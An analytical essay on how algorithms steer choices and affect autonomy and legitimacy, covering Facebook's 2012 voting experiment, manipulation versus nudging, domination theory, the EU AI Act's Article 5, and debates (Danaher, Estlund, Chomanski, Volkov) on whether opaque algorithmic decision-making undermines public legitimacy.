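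Experiments on persuasion have limited relevance to elections, because the researchers arrange the conversations. A campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and people who disagree with the chatbot can end the conversation. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of 5 in every 100 people who discuss an election with it, but only 1 voter in 1,000 does. The chatbot then changes 5 votes in every 100,000. A much less persuasive message that reaches everybody could easily change more votes.

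### A small effect on many people

Facebook sent such a message on the day of the 2012 American presidential election. Most adult users in the United States saw a banner with a link to their polling place, a button to tell friends they had voted, and the names of friends who had already done so. Many also saw posts in their feeds about friends who had used the button. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to public voting records and compared those assigned both the banner and the posts with the 1% assigned neither.

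Turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among the users who were assigned the messages, or about one extra voter for every 400 people. No user could have noticed an effect of that size in her own life. The team turned it into a national total as follows:

1. The group assigned both messages contained about 14.5 million users with matching voting records.
2. The records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national equivalent is 14.5 million ÷ 0.40 = 36.25 million.
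3. The direct effect is 0.0024 × 36.25 million = 87,000 extra voters, which the team rounded to 90,000.
4. Each close friend who was assigned the banner raised a person's own chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points, and people had about five close friends on average. That adds 0.001 × 5 × 36.25 million, or about 180,000 voters.

The total is about 270,000 people, two-thirds of whom voted because of their friends. The plausible range for the direct effect is 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 voters. Jones and colleagues could distinguish the effect from chance only after they accounted for whether people had voted in 2010. They also assumed that the messages had no effect on users they could not match to a voting record, so the total is too low if those users also responded.

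Facebook sent these messages to supporters of every party, so they may not have helped either candidate much. A company could instead send them only to people it expects to vote for its preferred candidate. If it chose a million of these users in one state and the direct effect were the same, that candidate would gain about 2,400 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

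With effects of this size, almost everyone who sees the message does what they would have done anyway, so it is hard to say that the company controls them. But the company may still decide a close election.

### What short trials cannot show

The feed trials lasted between ten days and six months, but many people have used the same platforms for over a decade. Small effects might build up or fade over that time. They cannot keep growing at the first week's rate, because a change of two degrees of warmth a week would exceed the whole 100-degree scale within a year. The effect must level off somewhere, but a one-week trial cannot show where.

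This is harder to study because researchers are reluctant, on ethical grounds, to expose people for months to something they suspect is harmful. For this reason, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. But if the results from X are a guide, removing an influence can be a poor test of the effect of introducing it.

Trials also compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss effects that reach both groups. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people who post learn from this what will spread. Suppose a senator notices that her angry posts reach ten times as many people as her calm ones, and stops writing calm ones. The change affects everybody who follows what she says, including users with chronological feeds and people who read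 about her in a newspaper. An experiment that gives half its participants a different feed will miss this, because both halves are exposed to the angrier posts. Influence between friends causes a similar problem. If the banner persuades one woman to vote and she takes along her sister, who is in the control group, the trial will underestimate the banner's effect.

Changes in what people want are even harder to detect. Most nudge trials measure how many people reach a fixed goal, such as getting vaccinated or joining a pension plan, but a feed may change the goal itself. Someone who joins to see pictures of her nieces may, after five years, look forward to political argument instead, and a survey would then record that the feed gives her what she likes. In the X experiment, people chose to follow activists whom the algorithm had introduced to them, which is an early stage of such a change.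 To find out how far such changes go, researchers would need to compare her with a similar person who had never used a ranked feed, over years in which neither of them changed platforms.

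## When steering a choice takes away freedom

A ride-hailing driver has worked eight hours on a Friday and is about to log out of the app, but the company wants her to keep driving until one in the morning. It could tell her that two concerts end at eleven and that drivers usually earn more on such nights. This is persuasion, because she can check the reason and weigh it. It could assign her next passenger automatically unless she taps "no", which is a nudge. It could manipulate her by working out from her records that she keeps driving whenever her rent is due, and telling her on those nights that she is €12 short of a target it has made up. Or it could threaten to close her account if she logs out early, which is coercion if she has no other income.

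She may drive until one in all four cases, so the result doesn't distinguish them. The manipulative version is close to real practice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber reminded drivers who tried to leave its app how close they were to an earnings goal. The paper doesn't say that this was necessarily manipulation, because many drivers probably understood what Uber was doing.

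### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about why she acted. Persuasion and coercion are open. The driver who faces a threat knows why she is still on the road, while the one who sees the made-up target thinks she is staying for the €12. Lying is one way to manipulate people, but a manipulator can also play on their desires or fears without saying anything false.

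On this account, manipulation harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and accepts. A manipulated person may pursue an end she never chose, or act for reasons that aren't really hers. Because manipulation damages the way she decides, it harms her even when it is done for her own good, although a large enough benefit, such as saving her life, could justify it.

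A default that an employer explains to its staff should pass this test. Suppose the employer enrols everyone in a pension and writes to them: "We have signed you up because people who mean to save often never get round to it. To leave, return this form." The default still relies on inertia, but the employer admits this and uses one weakness to correct another. Susser and colleagues are more critical of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level without comment, which they find "plausibly manipulative" because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice.

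Nudges often keep working when people know about them, so the letter may change hardly anyone's behaviour. Two firms could then end up with the same staff in the same pension, and only the one that sent no letter would have manipulated anybody. Susser and colleagues can accept this awkward result, because they are concerned with how people decide. But they think disclosure matters because people take a known influence into account, and an employee who reads the letter and still never gets round to the form doesn't seem to have done so.

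A truthful message can fail the test. In their example, a psychiatrist advertises only to people whom a program suspects of depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Every word of the advertisement may be true, and some of the people who see it may need a psychiatrist. But the psychiatrist hides from them why they are seeing it at that hour. Explaining the selection in the advertisement would remove the secrecy, and would probably horrify most readers. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied having used this to target advertisements.

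Machine learning makes the requirement of intention hard to apply. The company whose program learned to advertise loans to certain users after midnight intended only to get clicks, and may never have known about the pattern. A strict reading of the definition would clear it of manipulation. It seems better for the definition to cover anyone who sets a program to maximise clicks and doesn't check how it gets them, since otherwise companies could avoid the charge by not inspecting their software.

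*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be fully autonomous even while being manipulated, so critics need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Suppose the driver would have worked late anyway because her rent was due and, on reflection, approves of that choice. The company tricked her, but the decision still reflects her own priorities. The objection is convincing if autonomy means a lasting capacity, since a few dishonest messages may not damage it. But she could reasonably resent the trick even if no one had measured its effect on her.

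### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on the grounds that someone has to arrange the options somehow and that people who dislike the arrangement can opt out.

The first ground proves less than it seems to, because even if influence is unavoidable, aiming it at a goal is optional. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, but it could rotate the dishes every day. The layout would still influence diners, but nobody would be using it to steer them. Similarly, an employer could set no pension default and require each new employee to tick "yes" or "no" before the first payday. Still, if some influence is unavoidable, a critic can't reject a nudge merely because it influences people, and has to say which other arrangement would be better.

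Critics of nudging usually object to the nudger's motives or to its secrecy. Motives matter because the same technique can serve anyone. A website that turns a free trial into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels relies on the same inertia as automatic pension enrollment, but for the company's benefit. And when the influence is secret, people can't resist or reconsider it.

Both grounds for defending nudges, that they are unavoidable and that people can opt out, are weaker when the nudges are personal and adaptive. A feed needs some order, but it doesn't need one based on each user's habits, since putting the newest posts first requires no information about the user. A company can therefore defend personalisation as useful, but not as unavoidable. Opting out is also harder, since the only way to refuse all of a feed's nudges is to stop using it.

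A bad motive is no worse when the steering is personalized, but the steering can do more damage. If a supermarket hides its cheapest brand on the bottom shelf, every customer faces the same shelf, and a journalist can photograph it. If a program pressures only the customers it predicts will give in, most customers have nothing to complain about, and nobody outside the company sees the pattern.

The objection from secrecy often becomes stronger too. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a familiar device and focus only on what they are doing with it, and that an influence that adapts to each user is even harder to notice. Lazar suggests that hypernudging is straightforwardly manipulative, and that it is extractive, whereas ordinary nudging was meant to be paternalistic. This is too sweeping, because it doesn't fit a navigation app such as Google Maps. A driver knows that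 the app is directing her to turn left and can guess why, even if she doesn't know what Google does with the record of her journey.

Cosmos Institute describes a system meant only to help its user. It detects that she eats sensibly all day but "falls apart" at ten in the evening, and it can distinguish her hunger from her boredom. It keeps every option on the menu but rearranges them so that she is more likely to eat what she would choose if she were thinking clearly. If it works without her knowledge, Susser and colleagues would still object that she no longer understands her own behaviour. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. But their objection mostly disappears if she installed the system for this purpose and can look up how it works.

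### Handing choices to a tool

Danaher wrote *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (2019) while running a program that blocked him from opening distracting apps. The program restricted him, but it also helped him finish the chapter, which was what he most wanted to do. He takes his account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person is rational enough to plan how to reach her goals, has an adequate range of options, and is independent, meaning free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher adds that each of these conditions can be met to different degrees, and that some loss of independence may be worth a gain in the others.

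He thinks digital assistants do little damage to rationality, since they depend on users having plans of their own. They can limit people's options or help people choose among them. A recommender system may show only what suits the company that runs it, but someone facing ten million films in random order might never pick one. Psychologists call this the paradox of choice, and their studies have produced conflicting estimates of how large the effect is.

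He considers independence the condition most at risk, partly because a tool's maker still controls it after users have started to rely on it. For example, some insurers offer a discount to customers who let an app track their driving. If most careful drivers accept, the insurer may start to treat refusal as a sign of risk and charge more for it, which turns the offer into a threat.

Danaher (2020), in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, extends this approach from personal tools to algorithmic governance in general. He argues that both freedom and algocracy are broader ideas than the debate has assumed, and identifies five ways algorithms affect freedom. According to a summary of Danaher's chapter, algorithms can promote freedom by filtering options so that people feel less overwhelmed, and by creating "cognitive slack", where handing over some decisions leaves people more attention for the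 rest. They can also threaten the rationality of decisions, manipulate choices, and make people live within a system's constraints to avoid interference. He concludes that there is no single verdict on algocracy and freedom, and that each system needs its own assessment.

Assessing each case separately is sensible, but it leaves the hardest cases open. A feed that picks thirty posts out of thousands filters and steers in the same step, so its user can't accept the filtering without the steering. Someone assessing the feed still has to decide how much steering to accept in exchange for the filtering.

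In the 2019 chapter, Danaher suggests that algorithmic help is most likely to be worthwhile for individuals when a goal matters a great deal and reaching it means searching through thousands of options. He thinks people should hesitate to use it when the goal is trivial and easy to reach unaided, because they give up independence for almost nothing.

Scanlon's remark suggests nearly the opposite, since he felt even more strongly about choosing his own career and where to live than about choosing his furniture. Danaher's rule counts what a person gains from help with an important choice, but the more important the choice, the more she may also lose by not making it herself. One useful test is whether she cares about making the choice or only about the result. Few people choose a mortgage to express themselves, so a program that compares three thousand mortgages takes away little of its user's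 independence. Choosing a husband is at least as important and involves even more options, but most people would want to do it themselves. By this test, an agent that books a monthly train is close to harmless, even though the goal is minor, as long as its owner can see and change what it does.

Danaher also considers the reply that churches and states have always steered people. The Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans "from dawn to dusk and birth to death", so he isn't persuaded that the concentration of power in a few technology companies is a new kind of threat. He worries more about speed and scale, because people learned to resist influences that moved at a human pace. Personalisation could help people act on their considered preferences, but it often caters to their impulses, and people who each face a different influence find it harder to resist together.

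### Domination

Suppose the ride-hailing company never manipulates or threatens the driver, but could close her account at any time without giving a reason. She accepts unpopular trips and keeps her complaints to herself in case it does. She doesn't seem entirely free, even though nobody has interfered with her.

Republican political theory, in a sense unconnected with the American party, explains this by defining freedom as the absence of domination. In a post for IEET, Danaher drew an argument about algorithms from an article on surveillance by Hoye and Monaghan. In substance it runs:

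1. A person is free only if nobody is in a position to interfere arbitrarily in the core areas of her life, whether or not anyone does.
2. Algorithmic governance based on mass surveillance makes arbitrary interference possible in some of those areas.
3. Therefore, such governance makes people less free.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends the first premise with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has great legal power over his wife, Nora, but dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes. Pettit denies that she is free, because she can act only as long as Torvald is willing to let her. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, agree that freedom requires non-domination but think it requires more. A voter in a wheelchair isn't free to vote at a polling station that has only stairs, even if no one dominates her.

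The second premise depends on what counts as arbitrary and as a core area. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) cites Pettit's definition, that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A benefits office that can stop payments without a hearing comes close to meeting this definition. If claimants can appeal quickly to an independent tribunal, officials no longer act with impunity and the premise is much weaker. The premise is also weak for film recommendations, because they hardly touch a core area.

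Danaher's answer to the last point is "micro-domination", a term he takes from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. People in a care home may depend on others' goodwill to get up, eat and go outside. Each decision is too small to take to court, but together they shape the residents' lives. Danaher thinks many small algorithmic influences can add up in the same way. He cites Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She kept it off social media and avoided paying by card for anything related to it, and eventually her behaviour was flagged as potentially criminal. Her story shows that tracking is hard to avoid, but it isn't clear that the marketers had much power over what she did. In the IEET post, Danaher accepts that the second premise needs more examples.

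Theorists also disagree about whether domination requires an agent. Pettit says that only agents can dominate, so the weather cannot make anyone unfree in this sense. Hoye and Monaghan say that surveillance networks are so tangled that they function as if no agent were in charge, so the theory should allow for power without an agent. Danaher is unconvinced because companies can be agents too, and he doubts that extending the theory to systems nobody can control would be useful.

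According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own, and a caseworker who must follow it can't punish a claimant she dislikes or refuse one because she herself is hungry. But whoever sets the program's threshold can affect thousands of claimants at once. Sparks and Jayaram accept this kind of objection, and say the benefit depends on people being able to challenge decisions and influence those who run the system.

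Lazar prefers a less demanding idea of liberty, as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it. He argues first that nobody can remove the possibility of domination, and that trying to would be undesirable. For example, an agency strong enough to stop every company from abusing its power would itself have a great deal of power to abuse. Pettit answers that state power doesn't dominate citizens if they control it, but no real system of control is perfect.

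Suppose an online marketplace wrongly expels one seller in a thousand each year. A kinder manager takes over and the figure falls to one in ten thousand, though sellers still have no right of appeal. If the improvement is likely to last, Lazar can say that the sellers have more liberty, because their risk is lower. For Pettit, they are still unfree in the way Nora is, because they depend on the manager's goodwill.

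Lazar's second reason explains what is still wrong. He thinks "non-domination" combines several concerns that are clearer when separated: liberty, equality between people, and a community's ability to govern itself. The sellers are now safer, but they are still the manager's inferiors and have no say in the rules. This seems the better analysis, because it lets us recognise the improvement without excusing the arrangement. In practice the two views often support the same remedies. A right of appeal, for example, both lowers the risk and limits the manager's power.

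### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act defines harmful steering more narrowly than any of these theories. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. For manipulative techniques, this means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. Under both bans, the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm, so a company whose program detected the midnight loan pattern by itself couldn't use its ignorance of the pattern as a defence.

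Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition, the preamble also covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. But it says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

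The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission could then start investigating and enforcing. National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement, and member states should have designated them by August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, the enforcement rules had been in force for four months, too short a time for courts to settle how much distortion is "material" or how much harm is "significant".

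The thresholds leave most steering lawful under Article 5. The pension default is allowed, and map apps, targeted advertisements and feeds that slightly shift their users' opinions are allowed in most cases. An advertisement that pushes unaffordable loans on people in financial trouble is much more likely to be prohibited, because it exploits their economic situation and can do them serious harm. The driver's made-up €12 target is deceptive and changes her decision, but two more hours of paid work may not be significant harm unless she is too tired to drive safely.

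The secret ten o'clock menu would probably be lawful because it improves its user's health, and Article 5 bans damaging a person's decision-making only when significant harm results. Susser and colleagues regard that damage as a harm in itself. The Digital Services Act, another European law, partly fills the gap in Article 5 by forbidding online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, without requiring proof of significant harm. Neither ban stops the ride-hailing company from keeping the power to close the driver's account at will.

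## The argument that opaque algorithms undermine legitimacy

Public bodies can compel people, so they need a right to do so. A benefits claimant, for example, can't take her case to a different office, whereas a ride-hailing driver who resents the company's power over her can look for other work. Danaher argues that relying on opaque algorithms threatens public bodies' right to compel people. An algorithm is opaque if the people it affects cannot find out the reasons for its decisions, whatever makes those reasons inaccessible. Danaher modelled the argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best.

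### Estlund on rule by the wise

Estlund starts from a case for epistocracy that he rejects but finds hard to answer. In Danaher's restatement it has four steps:

1. People ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision procedures by outcomes that don't depend on the procedure.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes than everyone else.
3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
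4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

Many democrats deny the first step because they think politics is a matter of preference, or the second because they think nobody knows better than anyone else. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), Estlund finds both replies inadequate. Democracy shouldn't have to depend on the controversial philosophical position that there are no truths about what a society should do, and it is hard to believe that everyone understands politics equally well. As the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen notes in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Estlund instead attacks the third step, asking, "Who will know the knowers?" Even if some people are wise, none are so recognisably wise that every reasonable citizen has to accept their rule.

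Ten years later, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund applied this answer to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give every citizen a vote and educated citizens more than one. The proposal is a hard case because schooling is easier to verify than wisdom, and a well-educated population probably governs itself better. But university graduates may also be richer or whiter than the population as a whole, and the resulting biases could cancel out the benefits of their education. The state could correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender. Someone could still suspect that the sample contains too many racists, or has some other damaging trait that nobody has thought to look for.

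Estlund doesn't claim that this suspicion is true, only that the long history of privileged voters makes it a reasonable objection. That is enough to block Mill's scheme because, in Estlund's view, political authority must be justifiable to everyone whose objections are reasonable.

Estlund gives no general account of which objections count as reasonable, and his standard may be too demanding. Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that objections of this kind would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund accepts part of this point, since his argument also prevents anyone from defending equal votes on the grounds that some group has special insight. Their defenders would have to appeal to something else, such as fairness.

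### From wise people to opaque programs

Danaher first widens the idea of epistocracy. Estlund had in mind a stable class of superior people, but a society can also favour a group for its knowledge of one kind of decision, or for a short time. It can favour a computer program for the same reason. A tax agency might let a program choose whom to audit because the program finds more evasion than the inspectors do. Danaher's argument against this is short:

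1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

Danaher takes the first premise from Estlund's requirement that people must be able to accept the justification for a procedure. He reads this as a requirement that they can understand it. That changes the objection, because someone without a degree can understand why Mill would give graduates more votes and still reasonably reject the idea. Danaher sets that part of Estlund's case aside because he thinks it depends on suspicion of a fixed human elite.

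But the suspicion seems to apply to software too. Even if auditors report that a fraud program is more accurate than caseworkers, a claimant can wonder whether it has a bias the auditors didn't test for. An agency that explained its program clearly would meet Danaher's condition but might not meet Estlund's.

Danaher also separates opacity from what he calls hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data. Hiddenness raises privacy concerns, like those that led the European Court of Justice in 2014 to strike down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years. Opacity is a matter of political authority, and either problem can occur without the other. A claimant could agree to the use of every fact in her file and still have no idea why those facts led to a fraud flag. An office could also secretly buy her bank records and then apply a rule that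 anyone can follow, such as a savings limit.

Opacity can violate privacy rights. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how public bodies buy AI, describes a case in which the District Court of The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The court held that the system's interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. The article concludes that citizens cannot contest systems that are hidden from them.

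Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. People used to stock warehouses by putting similar things together, so a worker who wanted a novel could walk to the books and look under the author's name. Amazon's "chaotic storage" program gives each item a barcode and sends it to whichever shelf has room, so a novel may end up beside a toaster. The worker knows that the purpose is to save space and time, but can't find anything without a route from the program. Danaher fears that officials making public decisions will likewise adopt simple systems because they work, come to rely on them, and gradually replace them with systems that nobody can follow.

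The warehouse illustrates dependence better than incomprehensibility. Workers depend on the system because nobody can remember where a million items are, but anyone can understand the rule that put them there. The novel is next to the toaster because the shelf had a gap, and that fully explains its location. A fraud score built from hundreds of weak signals, however, may follow a rule that nobody can understand.

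### How much understanding is enough

Most taxpayers couldn't explain how their tax office chooses whom to audit, and few of them think this makes the audits illegitimate. But Danaher says the state fails to respect people as moral equals if it coerces them when all they know is that a program picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system relies on. He adds that they don't need an extremely detailed understanding, but doesn't say how much detail is enough.

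If the benefits office tells a claimant only that her file resembled old fraud cases, she can't do much with that explanation. If it says that a bank account she shares with another adult counted most heavily against her, she can answer that the other adult is her mother, who has dementia and can't manage money alone. A printout of four hundred numerical weights would be less useful to her, even though it contains more information. The right level of detail seems to be whatever lets her dispute the decision.

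Danaher and Lazar differ on who must be able to understand a decision-making procedure. For Danaher, it is the people the procedure affects. Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to those on whose behalf, or by whose licence, they act. These groups can differ. A border agency that uses a program to screen foreign visitors acts on behalf of its own country's citizens, so it might satisfy Lazar's condition while telling the visitors nothing. His condition also allows the public to hold an agency to account through journalists or legislators, even if most citizens never study the program. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Lazar requires that people can widely know about governing power and challenge it if necessary.

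*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) agrees with Danaher that opacity is a defect in legitimacy and not just an engineering problem, but it reaches this view by asking whether people can recognise power as rightful, which is close to asking about perceived legitimacy. It warns that unexplained decisions could undermine the beliefs on which legitimacy rests. A simple but false explanation might protect those beliefs very well, so the argument must also require that the reasons people receive are the real ones.

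Danaher's first premise, that procedures *must* allow comprehension, is also in tension with the mixed theory of legitimacy he prefers, which can trade some understanding for better results. Chomanski (2022), a philosopher whose paper starts from Danaher's argument, doubts that Danaher fully accepts a premise that strong. He proposes a weaker one, that a lack of comprehension and informed participation is a *prima facie* reason to think a decision less legitimate, though other considerations may outweigh it.

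This version makes legitimacy a matter of degree and puts the burden of justification on the government. It also fits Danaher's mixed theory much better. But the argument is no longer enough to condemn any particular system, because a government can admit that its fraud program is opaque and reply that the program finds enough fraud to make up for the opacity.

### The helicopter and the queen

An agency might say that its program is comprehensible because it has published the code and anyone can learn to read it. Chomanski answers with the example of a city, Springfield, whose charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council announces one widely and opens it to everyone, but holds it in a place reachable only by helicopter, so Mr. Burns, who is rich, can attend and Cletus, who is poor, can't. Chomanski thinks the council would be wrong even if everybody in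 Springfield had the same income, because taking part in democracy shouldn't cost that much.

Learning how an algorithm works is also expensive, and most voters have little reason to try, since a single vote almost never changes anything. When some cities introduced computer mapping systems to help residents take part in planning, participation didn't rise, probably for this reason. Few voters expect to be subject to a program used to predict child abuse or decide who stays in jail before trial. Those who are subject to one often belong to poor or marginalised groups, who can least afford the training. Chomanski concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to decide by algorithm unless the people most likely to be affected can understand the basis of the decisions.

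The second half of his paper seems to point the other way. It concerns a queen, Oona, who is trying you for a serious crime. The ideal Oona weighs the evidence carefully and gives her true reasons. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she wants to please the nobles. Chomanski then improves her in stages:

- **Advisor.** A sage looks at the same evidence and tells Oona whether you are guilty and how confident she is, but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona judges more accurately with this advice.
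- **Know-how.** Oona develops a skill that she can't put into words. Her verdicts become more accurate still, though sometimes she can say only that they feel right.
- **Defer.** The auditors find that the sage would do better alone than she and Oona do together, so Oona follows the sage whenever they disagree. Her accuracy now equals that of Oona with know-how.

Chomanski expects readers to welcome the know-how. If they do, he says, they should also welcome the deference, because it is just as accurate and Oona is just as unable to explain some of her verdicts. The sage stands for an opaque algorithm. Chomanski cites research in which statistical tools predicted more accurately than professionals, even those who had the tools to help them. He also acknowledges a dispute about COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. One study found it no more accurate than randomly chosen people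 without expertise. A later study replicated that result but found that the program did better under more realistic conditions.

He resolves the tension between the two halves by saying that the first unfairly compares real voters, who don't understand algorithms, with ideal voters, who understand everything else. Real voters mostly don't know how their government reaches decisions, with or without algorithms, so they have "little to lose". He concludes that people should look at whether algorithms improve outcomes.

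This works better for voters than for the people a decision singles out. A voter may sensibly ignore the rules on housing benefit, but a woman who has just lost hers has good reason to learn them. If a caseworker could have told her about the shared bank account and the program can't, she has lost an explanation that matters to her.

Much of the argument also depends on the auditors. They can rank Oona and the sage only if they know who was really guilty, and in most trials the verdict is the best record of that. Estlund's question about knowing the knowers therefore applies to the auditors too. It is easier to answer for a tax program, because a thorough audit can establish what somebody owed. The case for deferring to an opaque system is strongest where someone can check its answers independently, and much weaker for judgments of guilt or of a parent's fitness to keep a child.

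### Human experts are opaque too

Chomanski uses the realistic queen to raise a parity objection. If people accept opaque decisions from human experts and officials, they seem to have no grounds for rejecting equally opaque decisions from a program. Evidence on real judges supports the comparison. Chomanski cites a review of research on sentencing and bail, which found that judges' stated reasons were not a reliable guide to what influenced them. In one study, judges setting bail said they had considered a complex set of factors, including the accused's ties to the community, but they had actually followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

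Danaher considers a form of this objection, that citizens already rely on experts to explain things and decide for them. He agrees, but sees this reliance as a compromise between good results and good procedure. He says we should probably overcome it if we can. He also thinks data mining may make the compromise harder to defend by widening the gap between those who control the data and those the decisions affect.

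The first part of this answer doesn't help him much. If opaque experts are a tolerable compromise for now, then replacing one of them with an equally opaque but more accurate program leaves the public understanding no less than before. So he has to rely on the claim that the gap is growing. Whether it is growing is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from one agency to another.

A better answer is that the bail judges' reasons, though poor descriptions of their thinking, could still be useful to the accused. If a judge writes that a man has no ties to the city, his lawyer can disprove this on appeal with a lease and a letter from his employer. The lawyer can't do this when a program outputs only a score, because there is no stated reason to disprove.

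Legitimacy depends on control as well as reasons. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces rule by more knowledgeable people while avoiding Estlund's objections. Voters can dismiss a finance minister without understanding her economics. If Landa and Pevnick are right, democracy is compatible with deference to people who know more, and legitimacy depends on how those people gain power and how they can lose it.

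*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) identifies a limit to the parity objection. Rost argues that theories of governance have assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in their ability to think. A citizen who distrusts the central bank's economist can ask another economist, but if a system relied on reasoning that no human could follow, she could ask only another machine. The fraud programs and risk scores in most of these examples are far from that point, since a statistician with access to one could say a good deal about how it behaves.

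### Volkov and the question of whose duty it is

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies how opacity undermines legitimacy. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the government's obligations to the public or of the public's rights. But algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for judging human governments apply to algorithms with less force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

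The first part of this is persuasive. A secret ballot is opaque in one respect, because nobody can find out why each person voted as she did. The result is no less legitimate, because voters owe nobody an explanation. But an office that stops a payment does owe the claimant an explanation, and without one she can't defend herself.

The obvious reply to the second part is that officials have these duties even if programs don't. An office that buys a fraud program, for example, still has a duty to hear claimants. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) support this reply in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They describe a bureaucracy as a system for assigning responsibility to people, who ultimately answer to elected representatives. It depends on officials caring whether they are promoted, dismissed or sent to prison, which programs don't. Schmitz and Bryson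 call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink", and argue that these result from choices about the technology and the institution, not from AI as such.

Officials may keep the duty to give reasons but lose the means to fulfil it. According to *The contractual vacuum*, when a public body buys AI from an outside supplier, the body keeps formal responsibility for its decisions, but the factual basis for them moves outside it. A caseworker might then owe a claimant reasons that only the supplier has. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, fears that generative AI, which has several layers of opacity, will break these chains of answerability altogether. In such cases the office has violated the claimant's right to reasons because its program is opaque. This argument reaches Danaher's conclusion with one more step, and Volkov's account of opacity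 explains it well.

The reply is weaker against Volkov's opening case, a political system in which an algorithm oversees the governing. If no official could correct the algorithm or switch it off, there might be nobody who owed the public an explanation. But it would be strange if a government could escape its duty to explain by handing its power to something that has no duties. Citizens could still complain that the people who handed over that power had no right to.

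### Whether algorithms have to limit participation

Danaher's second premise is that relying on algorithms limits participation and comprehension. He accepts that designers could in principle build systems that people can follow, but thinks three things make this exceptionally difficult.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and agencies hide theirs so that people can't game them. Legislators could change the rules that allow this secrecy, but they would face powerful opposition. Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025) reports that studies by the research group AlgorithmWatch found meaningful transparency measures in very few government AI systems.

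Machine learning is another obstacle, because when a program derives its own rules, its programmers often can't tell why it produced a result. More interpretable methods exist, but they may involve trade-offs, and specialists tend to call a method interpretable if other specialists can interpret it.

Finally, systems interact. A fraud flag might depend on an address match from one supplier, an income estimate from the tax office and an identity check from a bank. Each organisation could understand its own part without anyone being able to explain the flag. Danaher thinks that untangling such a system would take a very long time, even if someone could do it.

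These obstacles are real, but none is inherent to algorithms. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies to Danaher that many decision systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. Schmitz and Bryson object to calling AI "necessarily opaque" and warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because officials who think no AI system can be accountable may not try to buy one that is. The second premise is therefore best read as a prediction about what governments will do if nobody stops them.

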